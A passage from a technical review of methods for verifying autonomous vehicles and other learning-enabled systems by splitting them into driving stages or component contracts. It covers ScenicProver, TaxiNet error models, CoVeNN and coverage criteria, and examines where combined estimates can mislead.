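Multiplying separate 95 percent bounds for the two components is a more obvious way to combine the results, but in Li's example it gives only 0.417. The gap between the two methods grows with the number of stages. With 2,995 failure-free runs of each of five stages, the joint calculation limits the failure rate of the whole drive to 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, while five separate bounds at 99 percent confidence add up to 0.77 percent.

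Uneven weights make the stored runs worth less than this. If half the runs have a weight of 1.6 and half have 0.4, the average squared weight is 1.36, so 1,000 stored runs are worth about 735 ordinary ones.

The large saving comes from using the same runs for many scenarios. Four primitives can form 4⁵ = 1,024 different sequences of five stages. Simulating each sequence 1,000 times takes about a million five-stage runs, or 5.12 million stage runs. Simulating each primitive 1,000 times takes 4,000 stage runs, which is 1,280 times less simulated time.

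The difference is smaller for a strong safety claim, because a sequence can repeat a stage. If the intersection is the only dangerous primitive, X → X → X → X → X fails about five times as often as a single intersection. To show that every sequence fails on fewer than one drive in a thousand, the analyst needs about 15,000 clean runs of each primitive, or 60,000 in total. Testing the whole system instead requires 2,995 clean runs of each of the 1,024 sequences, which takes about 256 times as long. Both figures leave out the time needed to compute the weights, and both are valid only if the failure rates of the stored runs hold for all the states in which cars arrive.

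This saving matters only if someone needs a separate result for each sequence. An analyst who wants the average failure rate over all 1,024 can draw a random sequence for each of 1,000 whole runs. Those runs take as long as 5,000 stage runs, only a quarter more than the 4,000 stored ones, and need no weights. Separate results are useful to a company that has to approve particular routes, or to a developer who wants to know which combinations are dangerous. But the errors in those results are correlated. If the 1,000 intersection runs happen to go unusually well, all 781 sequences that contain an intersection will look safer than they are.

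Watson and colleagues found a similar benefit with their finite-state models. They used Boeing's TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, and modelled two stages of 20 time steps each, one in bright light and one in the dark. Calculating a summary of each stage took about 80 seconds in total, after which combining the summaries in any order took almost no time. The worst-case failure probability was 3 percent for two bright stages, 32 percent for bright then dark, 37 percent for dark then bright, and 55 percent for two dark stages. Because the summaries treat each starting state separately, the analyst doesn't need density weights. But the analyst must be able to explicitly model everything except the sensor and the network.

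They also give a rule for sequences whose order nobody knows in advance. The analyst looks for a condition φ on the distribution of states such that, whenever φ holds at the start of a stage, the stage fails with probability at most ε and φ holds again for the drives that survive. Any sequence of k stages then fails with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In a small worked example, ε is 0.15, so the limit for five stages is 56 percent. The rule covers every order of the stages at once, but it can greatly overstate the risk because it assumes every stage is as risky as the worst one.

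Running simulations in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation. The runs to be stored for all four primitives can be simulated at the same time, whereas Yalcinkaya and colleagues need one stage's end states before they can start the next. Whole drives can also run in parallel, so 1,000 drives on 1,000 machines take only as long as the longest drive. Splitting each drive into five equal stages can then cut the wait to a fifth at best, and only if there are enough machines to run all the stages at once.

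Adding a rule also takes little extra work when runs are stored, since a program can replay them through a new automaton. Whole-system analysis has the same advantage, because the analyst can recheck recorded whole runs in the same way. In the timed test, Pomalapally and colleagues checked all four rules on the same 2,347 whole runs of S → X.

Decomposition does help when the surroundings change. If the roundabout gets a new layout, the analyst only has to simulate O again and can keep the runs of the other three primitives. But if the developer retrains the driving policy, all four sets of runs are out of date.

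## Splitting the system into components with contracts

An analyst can split the car into components, as well as splitting the road, to keep some of the old evidence when the driving policy changes. Engineers check each component, such as perception, control or brakes, against its own contract. They then have to show that the contracts together imply the rule for the whole car.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

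Computer scientists developed this approach, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*, long before self-driving cars. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al., 2025) traces compositional methods to a 1981 paper by Misra and Chandy, and the assume-guarantee form to a 1985 paper by Stark. Assume-guarantee reasoning is useful in model checking, where a program explores every state a system can reach. Two components with 1,000 states each can have a million joint states. If the program can check each component against a short assumption about the other, it has closer to 2,000 states to explore.

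Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) give the simplest rule in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*:

1. Component M₁ satisfies the property P whenever the assumption A holds.
2. The rest of the system, M₂, satisfies A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

For Follower, P is the gap rule, M₁ is the controller and the mechanics of the car, and M₂ is the camera and the vision software. A might be that the estimated gap is never off by more than half a metre. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) also separates perception from the rest of the system, because model checkers can handle the conventional parts but not the perception part.

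Two components often rely on each other's guarantees. Follower's vision may be accurate only while Leader is within 15 metres, and the controller may keep Leader within 15 metres only while the vision is accurate. The argument can still work by induction over time. If the drive starts with a proper gap, and if a proper gap and accurate estimates up to any moment guarantee both at the next moment, then both last for the whole drive.

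Choosing A is difficult. If it is too weak, the controller can't keep the gap, and if it is too strong, no camera can meet it. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote contracts by hand for the perception and control of an existing driving AI, and adjusted them using two checks. They used a model checker to test whether the contracts ruled out crashes, which caught contracts that were too weak. They then monitored the contracts on simulated highway drives, which caught contracts that were too strong. Their perception contract allows an error of 2 metres in another car's position.

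The monitoring also helps with debugging. When the car crashed, the broken contract showed which component was at fault. Goyal and colleagues also found component failures that could have caused a crash but didn't. A test that only counts crashes would miss these failures.

### Evidence for each contract

ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues, extends this reasoning to contracts that hold only with some probability. A contract is a pair of an assumption A and a guarantee G, and a run satisfies it if

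A ⇒ G

A run that breaks the contract's assumption satisfies the contract, whatever the component does. A system that satisfies its contract on 99 percent of runs may be safe on fewer than 99 percent, because some of those runs may have satisfied it only by breaking the assumption.

For each contract, the engineer supplies evidence that gives a lower bound p on the probability that a run satisfies it, at a confidence c. ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence:

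- **Proof.** The engineer writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. If the proof is correct, p is 1. The tool can translate only simple code into Lean, mainly arithmetic without loops.
- **Testing.** The tool simulates a fixed number of runs and calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound.
- **Assumption.** The engineer enters p and c on the basis of outside evidence, such as a sensor's specification or a separate test of the brakes.

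Engineers can prove contracts for neural networks, but the proofs cover little. Păsăreanu and colleagues studied networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They grouped known inputs into clusters and used a solver to prove contracts for each cluster's region. In 125 regions the network always gives the same, correct advice, and in 52 it never makes one particular mistake. But each network has only five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and the contracts don't apply outside the regions. When a network receives a constant stream of new camera images, engineers usually have to test it or replace it in the analysis with a statistical model of its errors.

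### Combining the evidence

Suppose that perception satisfies its contract with probability at least p₁, and the rest of the car with probability at least p₂. At least one contract fails with probability at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), so

P(both contracts hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

This *composition* rule holds whether or not the components fail independently. Ten components with a bound of 99 percent each give a bound of 90 percent for the whole system. If the failures were known to be independent, the result would be 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, which is only 0.4 percentage points higher. The system's bound is lower than each component's mainly because any of the ten components can fail.

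The confidence levels also multiply if the evidence for each contract is independent. To show by testing alone that a ten-component system works on 99.9 percent of runs at 95 percent confidence, the analyst needs a bound of 99.99 percent for each component at about 99.5 percent confidence. That takes about 53,000 tests of each component without a failure, or 530,000 in total, compared with 2,995 runs of the whole system without a failure. Splitting the system therefore saves time only if component tests are much faster than whole-system runs, or if engineers can prove most of the contracts, since a component with a proven contract has p = 1 and doesn't lower the bound.

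*Refinement* replaces a contract with a weaker one. For example, a perception contract that limits the error to 0.1 metres can be replaced with one that limits it to 0.5 metres, with the same probability and confidence. The last step of the argument for the whole car is also a refinement, because the engineer has to show that accurate distances, prompt braking signals and working brakes together keep the car from getting too close. ScenicProver uses the program Pacti to prove the simpler refinements automatically, and engineers prove the others in Lean.

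*Weak merge*, an operator that Vin and colleagues introduce, joins two contracts for the same component in different conditions. If the first contract covers a share s of the runs and the second covers the rest, the merged contract holds with probability at least

s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₂

If engineers have a proof for 35 percent of cases and a bound of 95 percent for the rest, the combined bound is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.95, or 96.75 percent.

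The engineer rarely knows s exactly, so ScenicProver samples starting situations. If the proof applies to a situation, ScenicProver counts it as passed without simulating it. It simulates the others and calculates one Clopper–Pearson bound from all the samples. This saves time only if the program can determine from the starting situation that the proof applies, for example because the weather is fixed for the whole run.

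If a proof covers a fraction s of cases and every simulated run passes, n simulations count as about n/(1 − s) runs. Covering 35 percent of cases increases the effective number of runs by about half, and a tenfold increase requires covering 90 percent.

### Emergency braking

In the first case study by Vin and colleagues, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Three sensors measure the distance, and the software uses the median of their readings. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate to within 0.1 metres if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The median of three numbers lies between any two of them, so when the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. Both guarantees apply in about 35 percent of the simulated situations.

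| Component and contract | Evidence | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception: distance accurate to 0.1 metres when both guarantees apply | Proof from the assumed guarantees | 100% |
| Perception: the same accuracy in other conditions | 3,643 valid simulated runs, 197 failures | 93.34% |
| Speedometer: exact speed | Assumed | 100% |
| Control: full braking when the measured distance is too short | Proof | 100% |
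| Brakes: a fixed loss of speed at each step | Assumed | 99% |

In eight hours, ScenicProver simulated the 3,643 runs and counted 1,876 further situations as passed. The merged bound for perception is 95.59 percent, which together with the 99 percent for the brakes gives 94.59 percent for the whole car at 99.8 percent confidence. Eight hours of testing without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55 percent. Vin and colleagues report that their method exceeded this figure within 15 minutes. At the average speed and failure rate of the full test, this would have taken about 40 minutes, so the first runs probably went unusually well.

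The 91.55 percent comes from a test that only checks whether perception stays accurate throughout each run, although Vin and colleagues describe it as the result of testing the system as a whole. The figure also depends on the assumed 99 percent for the brakes. A single inaccurate reading makes a run fail even if the car keeps its distance. If the car kept its distance in all 3,594 valid runs of this baseline test, counting those runs as successes would support a bound of 99.8 percent, far above either published figure.

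The two tests also imply different failure rates for perception. If perception never fails where both sensor guarantees apply, the 197 failures elsewhere correspond to a failure rate of 3.6 percent over all conditions. At that rate, the baseline test, which used the same scenario program, should have produced about 128 failures. It produced 220, far more than chance can explain. Either the simulated radar and laser sometimes exceed their assumed error limits, or the tests differed in some other way.

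Most of the reported gain comes from this disagreement. With 128 failures, the baseline would have reached about 94.4 percent, and the sensor guarantees would have added 0.2 percentage points instead of three. If the simulated sensors do break their guarantees, the bound of 94.59 percent no longer follows. At 99.9 percent confidence, the baseline test puts perception's true success rate at no more than about 95.0 percent, which is below the combined analysis's minimum of 95.59 percent.

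### A drone in wind

The second case study has a cleaner comparison. A drone flies along a wall and must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor, but must also move closer when it is too far away. It makes two estimates of its position, one from satellite signals and one from a camera combined with motion sensors. Vin and colleagues assume that the satellite estimate is accurate to 0.3 metres when reception is good, and that the camera estimate is equally accurate when the wind is at most 6 metres per second. They also assume limits on how far the wind can push the drone off its commanded path.

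All these conditions hold in 53 percent of situations, and for those a proof covers the complete drone. In eight hours, ScenicProver simulated 1,738 runs in the other situations and found no failures. It also counted 1,980 situations covered by the proof as passed, which gave a lower bound of 99.81 percent on the pass rate, at 99.9 percent confidence. Eight hours of testing the whole drone produced 1,752 runs, also without a failure, and a lower bound of 99.61 percent.

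The upper limit on the failure rate therefore fell by half, from 0.39 to 0.19 percent. Whole-drone testing would have needed about 17 hours to reach the same result. Importance sampling saved far more in the highway experiments by Feng and colleagues, where it cut the number of drives by a factor of 2,100. Engineers would need proofs for 99.95 percent of situations to match that factor with weak merge. An analyst could use both methods, with proofs for the easy conditions and importance sampling for the rest.

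Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, but Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. A wrong proof from the AI won't be accepted, because ScenicProver generates the theorem from the contracts and Lean checks every step. An engineer can still write a contract that leaves out something important.

In both case studies, the time saved depends entirely on the assumed guarantees for the sensors and, in the drone's case, for its response to commands. If engineers had to establish those guarantees by testing in the same simulator, the tests would take up some or all of that time. The simulated sensors are also much simpler than real ones. The braking system's camera outputs the true distance plus a small random error, and the drone's position estimators work in a similar way. Neither study runs a neural network for perception, so the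 results show how to combine evidence about components, but not how hard it is to get that evidence for a learned component.

### Retesting after a change

According to Vin and colleagues, only the components that have changed need new tests or proofs. This is true of proofs, since a proof about the braking software holds on every possible run and so stays valid when the developer replaces the camera. The argument about the median also holds for any camera, so the 35 percent of situations it covers need no new work. But the developer has to repeat the simulations for the other 65 percent, which took the entire eight hours. Developers are most likely to retrain the camera's network, which is also the component whose contract depends on simulation.

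Test results carry over less reliably. A test measures how often perception is accurate on the runs that the current car produces. If a new controller follows other vehicles more closely, the camera will record different images, and perception may fail more often even though it hasn't changed. To keep the old result, engineers have to show that the new controller doesn't make difficult images more common, or use a bound that holds for every following distance the car may use. The drone's simulation results can't be reused in this way, because each simulation involves the complete drone, and a change to any part could alter the outcome.

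### Replacing perception with a table of its errors

The analyst can also measure the network's errors and put them into a model of the system, instead of proving or testing a perception contract. Watson and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. They divided the aircraft's distance from the centreline into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. They added an error state for an aircraft more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

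For each state s and lighting condition, Watson and colleagues ran TaxiNet on recorded images and counted how often it returned each estimate y. If C(s, y) is this count, the probability of the estimate is

α(s, y) = C(s, y) / Σ_y′ C(s, y′)

The controller g turns the estimate into a steering command, and a model f of the aircraft's motion gives the next state. The probability of moving from s to s′ in one step is therefore

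P(s, s′) = Σ_y α(s, y) × [f(s, g(y)) = s′]

where the bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. A model checker can calculate exactly how likely the chain is to reach the error state within a given number of steps. The network only has to process the recorded images, so its size hardly affects the calculation.

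TaxiNet identifies the correct heading band in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead, it reports a turn to one particular side more often (621 times) than the correct state (499 times). A controller that reacts to these readings will tend to steer the aircraft off the centreline.

This method comes from earlier work by Păsăreanu and others, which used a single table for all lighting conditions. With such a table, the failure probability over 40 steps is 31 percent for an aircraft that probably starts centred and straight, which hides the difference between 3 percent for two bright stages and 55 percent for two dark ones. A developer relying on this average would reject the system even for daytime use and underestimate the danger at night. The failure probability also depends on the starting position,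 rising in bright light from 3 to as much as 22 percent if the aircraft probably starts at the far right of the taxiway.

The second case study uses a simulated small racing car that estimates its position from 21 laser measurements. The table gives the highest failure probability for four consecutive track segments, where failure means hitting the edge or taking too long. In each column, the car starts from the stated position with a probability of at least 90 percent.

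| Track | Start centred and straight | Start on the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four straights | 0% | 0% |
| Four right turns | 7% | 21% |
| Four left turns | 34% | 80% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6% | 20% |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 51% | 51% |

A car that starts centred is in more danger on a track with one left turn than on a track with four, apparently because it comes out of the two straights in a position from which it often fails the turn. A developer who tested left turns only from a centred start would miss this.

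Watson and colleagues also applied their rule for stages in an unknown order, which limits the failure probability over k stages to 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For any order of bright and dark stages, the smallest ε they report is 0.306, so the limit is 52 percent after two stages and 84 percent after five. For the racing car on any mixture of segments, ε is 0.74 and the limit is practically useless. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13 and the limit for four segments is 43 percent, while the exact failure probability for four right turns from a centred start is 7 percent. A developer can use these results to decide which tracks to exclude, but not to show that the car is safe on the others.

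The error model can give very small failure probabilities from a modest number of images, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive errors. Multiplying them is correct only if each error depends on just the lighting and the current state. If one reading in ten is wrong, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three wrong readings in a row, the model gives a 0.1 percent probability that any three successive readings are all wrong. But if a shadow causes the errors and stays in view for all three readings, the true probability could be close to 10 percent.

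The model also treats the measured shares as exact. The table for bright images includes 239 images in which TaxiNet never mistakes one particular turn for a turn in the opposite direction, so the model treats this mistake as impossible in that state. But 239 images without this mistake would show with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below about 1.2 percent. Watson and colleagues advise taking the calculated failure probabilities "with a grain of salt", partly because the models are so simplified.

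*Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, 2024) also describes a worst-case version, which needs no error probabilities. The analyst derives a specification for perception from the safety rule for the whole system, as Seshia and colleagues suggested. A monitor can then check the network's outputs against the specification while the system runs.

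### Searching for failures in one component

Engineers can also split a system to find failures faster, without estimating how often they happen. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) develops such a method and applies it to an emergency braking system that uses radar for obstacles within 30 metres and an image classifier for those further away. Searching all possible camera images is infeasible, because an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values.

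The researchers first simulated the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. If the car avoids a crash at a given speed and distance with the first classifier but not the second, the real classifier's answer may decide whether it crashes. Only these combinations of speed and distance need further study. For them, the researchers generated road pictures that varied only in brightness and in the sideways position and distance of the vehicle ahead. They ran the classifier alone on these pictures and simulated the complete car only for the mistakes that looked likely to cause a crash.

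AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, tended to miss a vehicle in the middle of the road when the picture was dim. This mistake led to a crash when the test car started at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres away, but not when it started at the same speed and 45 metres away. In another crash, with a different starting speed and distance, moving the vehicle ahead to the side of the road allowed the classifier to recognise it and the car to stop in time.

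Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than 5 metres away, but this had no effect because the radar covers that range. An engineer who only measured the classifiers' accuracy would count all these mistakes equally. Dreossi and colleagues separated the dangerous ones from the harmless ones with relatively few simulations of the complete car. However, they chose the three kinds of variation by hand, so the search can't find failures that depend on anything else, such as the vehicle's colour.

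### Splitting a neural network

Assume-guarantee reasoning can also work inside a single network. Verification tools often run out of memory on deep networks, so Duong and colleagues split a network into consecutive blocks of layers. Their program, CoVeNN, proves that each block's outputs stay within certain ranges, which become the assumptions for the next block. If the final block then has the required property, so does the whole network. Each proof holds for every permitted input, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of blocks grows, unlike with probabilistic contracts.

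The ranges can still be too wide for the proof to succeed. In a small example, CoVeNN first proves that one intermediate value lies between −5 and 5. Sample inputs produce only values between −2 and 2, so CoVeNN tries to prove a range from −3 to 3. This fails, but the attempt shows that the value stays between −4 and 4, and with this narrower range the proof for the next block succeeds.

Duong and colleagues tested 140 properties on seven networks, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. CoVeNN proved 95 of them, nearly seven times as many as the better of two leading tools, which proved 14 without splitting the networks. On the deepest network, which had 110 convolutional layers, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties and the other tools proved none. CoVeNN had no advantage on the smallest image classifier, which fits in memory without splitting.

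Even the deepest of these networks had only about 700,000 parameters. The properties also covered only small changes to single images. To prove a perception contract for a car, engineers would have to extend such results to all the images the camera could record on a drive, and nobody has a precise description of that set.

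## Checking that the parts add up to the whole

An analyst can test every stage and every component correctly and still get the wrong answer for the whole car. The mistake is then in an assumption about how the parts fit together, which testing each part on its own can't reveal.

### Starting states that nobody tested

Suppose a car leaves a curve off-centre on 5 percent of drives and then enters an intersection. The analyst has simulated the intersection 1,000 times, always starting in the centre of the lane, and the car failed 0.1 percent of the time. If the car never fails on the curve, the combined estimate is also 0.1 percent. But cars that arrive off-centre fail 20 percent of the time, so the true failure rate is

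0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

Weighting can't fix this, because there are no off-centre runs to reweight. Pomalapally and colleagues assume that the arriving and starting states overlap, but do not test for it. They attribute the largest gap in their results to poor overlap between these states.

A common warning sign is the *effective sample size*, which estimates how many equally weighted runs the weighted ones are worth:

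n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 stored intersection runs do start off-centre. If half of all cars arrived off-centre, each of those ten runs would have to count 50 times, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. The analyst would know that the estimate depended on very few runs.

If 5 percent of cars arrive off-centre, each of the ten off-centre runs counts only five times. The effective sample size is then about 860, which seems adequate even though all the evidence about off-centre arrivals comes from those ten runs. There is an 11 percent chance that all ten pass, and the estimate would then be about 0.1 percent again. The analyst should therefore also calculate the effective sample size separately for each group of arriving states that might be dangerous.

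If no stored run starts off-centre, the effective sample size is even more misleading. Every run gets the same weight, 0.95, so the formula gives the full 1,000. The missing 5 percent shows up only in the average weight, which should be 1. Some programs divide by the sum of the weights to make the estimate more stable, which removes this sign as well.

Comparing the end states of the curve runs with the starting states of the intersection runs is safer and takes no new simulation. About 50 of the 1,000 curve runs end off-centre, where no intersection run begins. Until the analyst simulates the intersection from those positions, the cautious assumption is that all of those drives fail, which raises the estimate to 5.1 percent. Another 300 runs from off-centre starts would produce about 60 failures and make the problem obvious.

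The comparison has to look at combinations of variables, because the stored runs may include off-centre starts and fast starts but none that are both. One way to find such gaps is to measure how far each arriving state is from the nearest stored starting state and inspect those that are farthest away.

### Memory that crosses the cut

Chaining stages together also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects the rest of the drive. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give a simple condition for braking. Let B(v) be the distance a car needs to stop from speed v, and B(v, v′) the distance it needs to slow from v to v′. If braking depends only on the current speed, then

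B(v) = B(v, v′) + B(v′)

A year later, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked eight openly available autopilots for this kind of consistency. Seven were inconsistent in braking, and all eight were inconsistent in acceleration. When Apollo started at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22 metres.

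One of the acceleration tests ended in a crash. The CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot had to cross a road ahead of an approaching vehicle. In the first run, it started at 5 metres per second, accelerated and got across safely. About half a second into that run, it had reached 6.3 metres per second and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres from the crossing point. When the researchers started a new run from exactly that situation, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the vehicles collided.

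Li and colleagues attribute these results to the design of the autopilots. Their tests describe a car mainly by its position and speed, so some of the difference might also come from brake pressure or acceleration that the restart didn't restore. Either way, a stage that starts from the recorded state won't reproduce the second half of a real drive. In these examples, the restarted car did worse, so a combined analysis would make the car look more dangerous than it is. The analysis can also make a car look safer than it is, for example if the controller has built up a steering error on the curve and restarting erases it.

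Perception can have memory too. The drone that Vin and colleagues tested takes the median of two sensor readings and its own previous estimate, so a single bad reading has little effect. If an analyst cut the flight in two and restarted this filter without its previous estimate, a bad reading at the start of the second stage could do more harm than it would in a continuous flight. ScenicProver makes engineers declare each component's internal state, which helps the analyst see what to carry across the cut, but the simulator also has a hidden state.

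Hidden memory is easy to test for. The analyst pauses a complete drive at the cut, lets one copy continue normally, and restarts a second copy from the recorded variables alone, using the same random numbers. If the simulator is otherwise repeatable, any difference between the two copies comes from something the record left out. A few dozen pairs may be enough, because the cars' paths can differ visibly even when neither car fails.

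If the copies differ, a staged analysis can save the complete state of the simulator and the software at the end of each stage. This doesn't work for primitives simulated separately, since those runs have no earlier stage to continue from. The analyst can instead start each run a few seconds before its stage and ignore the results from those seconds, but this works only if the memory fades by the time the stage begins.

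### Failures with a shared cause

Splitting a system into components creates a similar problem. Suppose a car has two redundant distance sensors and is in danger only if both fail. Each fails on one drive in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one drive in a million. But if a fraction β of each sensor's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as heavy rain, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

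where p is the failure rate of each sensor. With β at one tenth, the result is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent sensors. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so making the separate failures rarer would hardly help.

If the analyst knows nothing about how the failures are related, the second sensor doesn't improve the guarantee. The two might always fail together, so the only safe limit is one in 1,000. ScenicProver's composition rule avoids this problem by adding failure probabilities instead of multiplying them.

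The braking study by Vin and colleagues shows how a simulation can leave out a shared cause. Rain can disable the simulated laser but has no effect on the simulated camera. If real rain disabled both, two of the three readings could be wrong, and their median could be wrong too. Simulating the complete car wouldn't reveal this either.

When the simulator does include the shared cause, the analyst can find it by running both sensors on the same drives. In 30,000 drives, each sensor fails about 30 times. If a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, about three of them coincide, whereas independent sensors would almost certainly never fail together. Testing the sensors separately can't show whether their failures coincide, however many runs the tests include.

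ScenicProver assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but not that the failures are. If the analyst tested two sensors on separate random samples of drives, the evidence about them is independent even though the sensors may fail together in every storm. But a single set of runs can supply evidence for several contracts, as Vin and colleagues point out, and that evidence is not independent even if the components never fail together.

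This second kind of dependence usually lowers the combined confidence only slightly. Two independent results at 99.9 percent confidence have a combined confidence of 0.999², or 99.8001 percent. If they are not independent, the analyst can add the two error probabilities and still claim 99.8 percent. The difference is larger for weaker evidence. Ten results at 95 percent confidence give a combined 60 percent if they are independent, but only 50 percent otherwise. Neither calculation corrects for a flaw that affects every test, such as simulated rain that is too light.

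### Faults that need several vehicles

Some faults appear only when enough vehicles meet. If self-driving cars always give way to a car on their right, any two or three of them can sort out who goes first at a crossroads without signs, because at least one has nobody on its right. If four arrive at once, one from each direction, they all wait forever, a fault that no test with two or three cars would reveal.

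Li and colleagues observed a milder effect with LMDrive, an end-to-end AI autopilot. When one vehicle was approaching from 35 metres away, LMDrive merged ahead of it. When a second vehicle followed 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting was safe, but the second vehicle should have made no difference, and a test with one vehicle would have predicted the wrong behaviour. To look for such effects, an analyst can group complete drives by the number of nearby vehicles and check whether the results change in ways that the smaller tests don't predict.

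In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) argue that good design can rule out collisions of this kind. Traffic rules give each vehicle its own free space. If every vehicle drives safely within its space, the whole system is safe, however many vehicles there are. Engineers then only have to verify one vehicle in three types of situation: on an open road, at a merge and at a crossing. Bozga and Sifakis prove that safe driving in each type implies safe driving on a whole journey, provided that the transitions between situations meet certain timing conditions.

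The proof assumes that perception works and that other road users obey the rules. It guarantees safety but not progress, so it allows four cars to wait for ever. It applies to autopilots with a separate, carefully designed policy for each type of situation, and the restart tests suggest that existing autopilots behave less consistently than these.

### Sifakis on manoeuvres and coverage

Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner and co-author of all three of these papers, considers combinations the harder part. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he says that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they must then verify the combinations. He also says that testing requires a coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests have reached every dangerous situation. Ordinary software has well-established criteria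 of this kind, but nobody has established one for self-driving cars. Without one, he sees no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Sifakis has a professional interest in the piece-by-piece approach because he advises Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis and testing them this way.

Li and colleagues require that two sets of tests with the same coverage give about the same score. Counts of accidents can easily fail this requirement. In 2025 they cited 330 scenarios from the test generator DoppelTest. Of these, 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those accidents were distinct.

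Coverage also depends on being able to infer the result of one test from another. The restart tests undermine one such inference, since a car that completes a manoeuvre may fail if it starts halfway through. Li and colleagues found that five of the eight autopilots could pass a hard test but fail an easier one, which violates another assumption engineers like to make. Apollo, for example, had safety failures in 3.9 percent of the lane-change tests, in situations that were easier than ones it had passed.

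Researchers have proposed many coverage criteria, but none is generally accepted. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a large literature, and *SCOUT* (2025) cites separate measures based on physical surroundings, test parameters and the meaning of the scene.

Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta built a working example for highways in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*. They list combinations of behaviour by the surrounding vehicles, such as a sequence of lane changes. A model checker tries to prove that each combination can't happen. If it finds a counterexample, which is a scenario where the combination does happen, the program simulates that scenario. A monitor then checks whether the car was safe and whether the intended combination occurred. The second check matters because a test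 of cutting in is worthless if the other car never cuts in. But full coverage by this criterion only means that the tests reached every combination in the engineers' model.

Sifakis's conclusion is too strong for claims about averages, because a random sample of complete drives can put an upper bound on the average failure rate in a stated scenario without any coverage criterion. He is right about claims that a car can handle every dangerous situation, and about combined results in which a transition counts as safe because the car passed the manoeuvres before and after it.

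### Keeping a reserve of whole-system runs

An analyst who has split the problem into parts can still check that the parts fit together by reserving some of the simulation budget for complete drives. These drives have to be sampled at random from the whole scenario and not used to produce the combined estimate.

In the example with the curve and the intersection, the combined estimate of 0.1 percent implies an average of 0.6 failures in 600 complete drives, while the true rate of 1.1 percent produces an average of 6.6. An analyst who decides beforehand to reject the combined estimate if three or more drives fail will catch the error about 96 percent of the time, and would reject a correct estimate about 2 percent of the time.

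To size the reserve, the analyst first decides the smallest error that would matter. If the analysis of the parts misses failures that occur on a fraction d of complete drives, the formula for clean runs, with d in place of q, gives the number of complete drives needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such failure.

| Failures that the parts miss | Complete drives for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 600 drives |
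| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 6% |

The two sensors with a shared cause of failure belong in the last row, so a reserve of 600 drives would probably miss their joint failure. If all 600 drives are safe, the analyst can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the car fails on fewer than 0.5 percent of drives. Showing a lower failure rate with complete drives alone would take as many of them as if the analyst had never split the problem. A smaller reserve can catch large mistakes in how the parts were combined, but a strong safety claim then also needs an argument that the joins don't cause rarer failures.

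The analyst learns more from the reserve by recording the car's state at each join as well as the final result. As few as 59 complete drives give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one off-centre arrival. Importance sampling can also make the reserve more sensitive, as long as it targets the right dangers.

A long drive can test many joins between manoeuvres. Sifakis's 15 manoeuvres form 225 ordered pairs, counting repeats. A drive of 21 randomly chosen manoeuvres contains 20 joins, so a pair that fails 1 percent of the time causes a failure on about one drive in 1,100. About 3,400 such drives would give a 95 percent chance of exposing any particular faulty pair. If a fault appears only after three particular manoeuvres in a row, and only 1 percent of the times they occur, the number rises to about 53,000. A reserve can therefore cover pairs, but it soon becomes too small for longer combinations.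 Manoeuvres that rarely follow one another in ordinary traffic need extra runs aimed at them.

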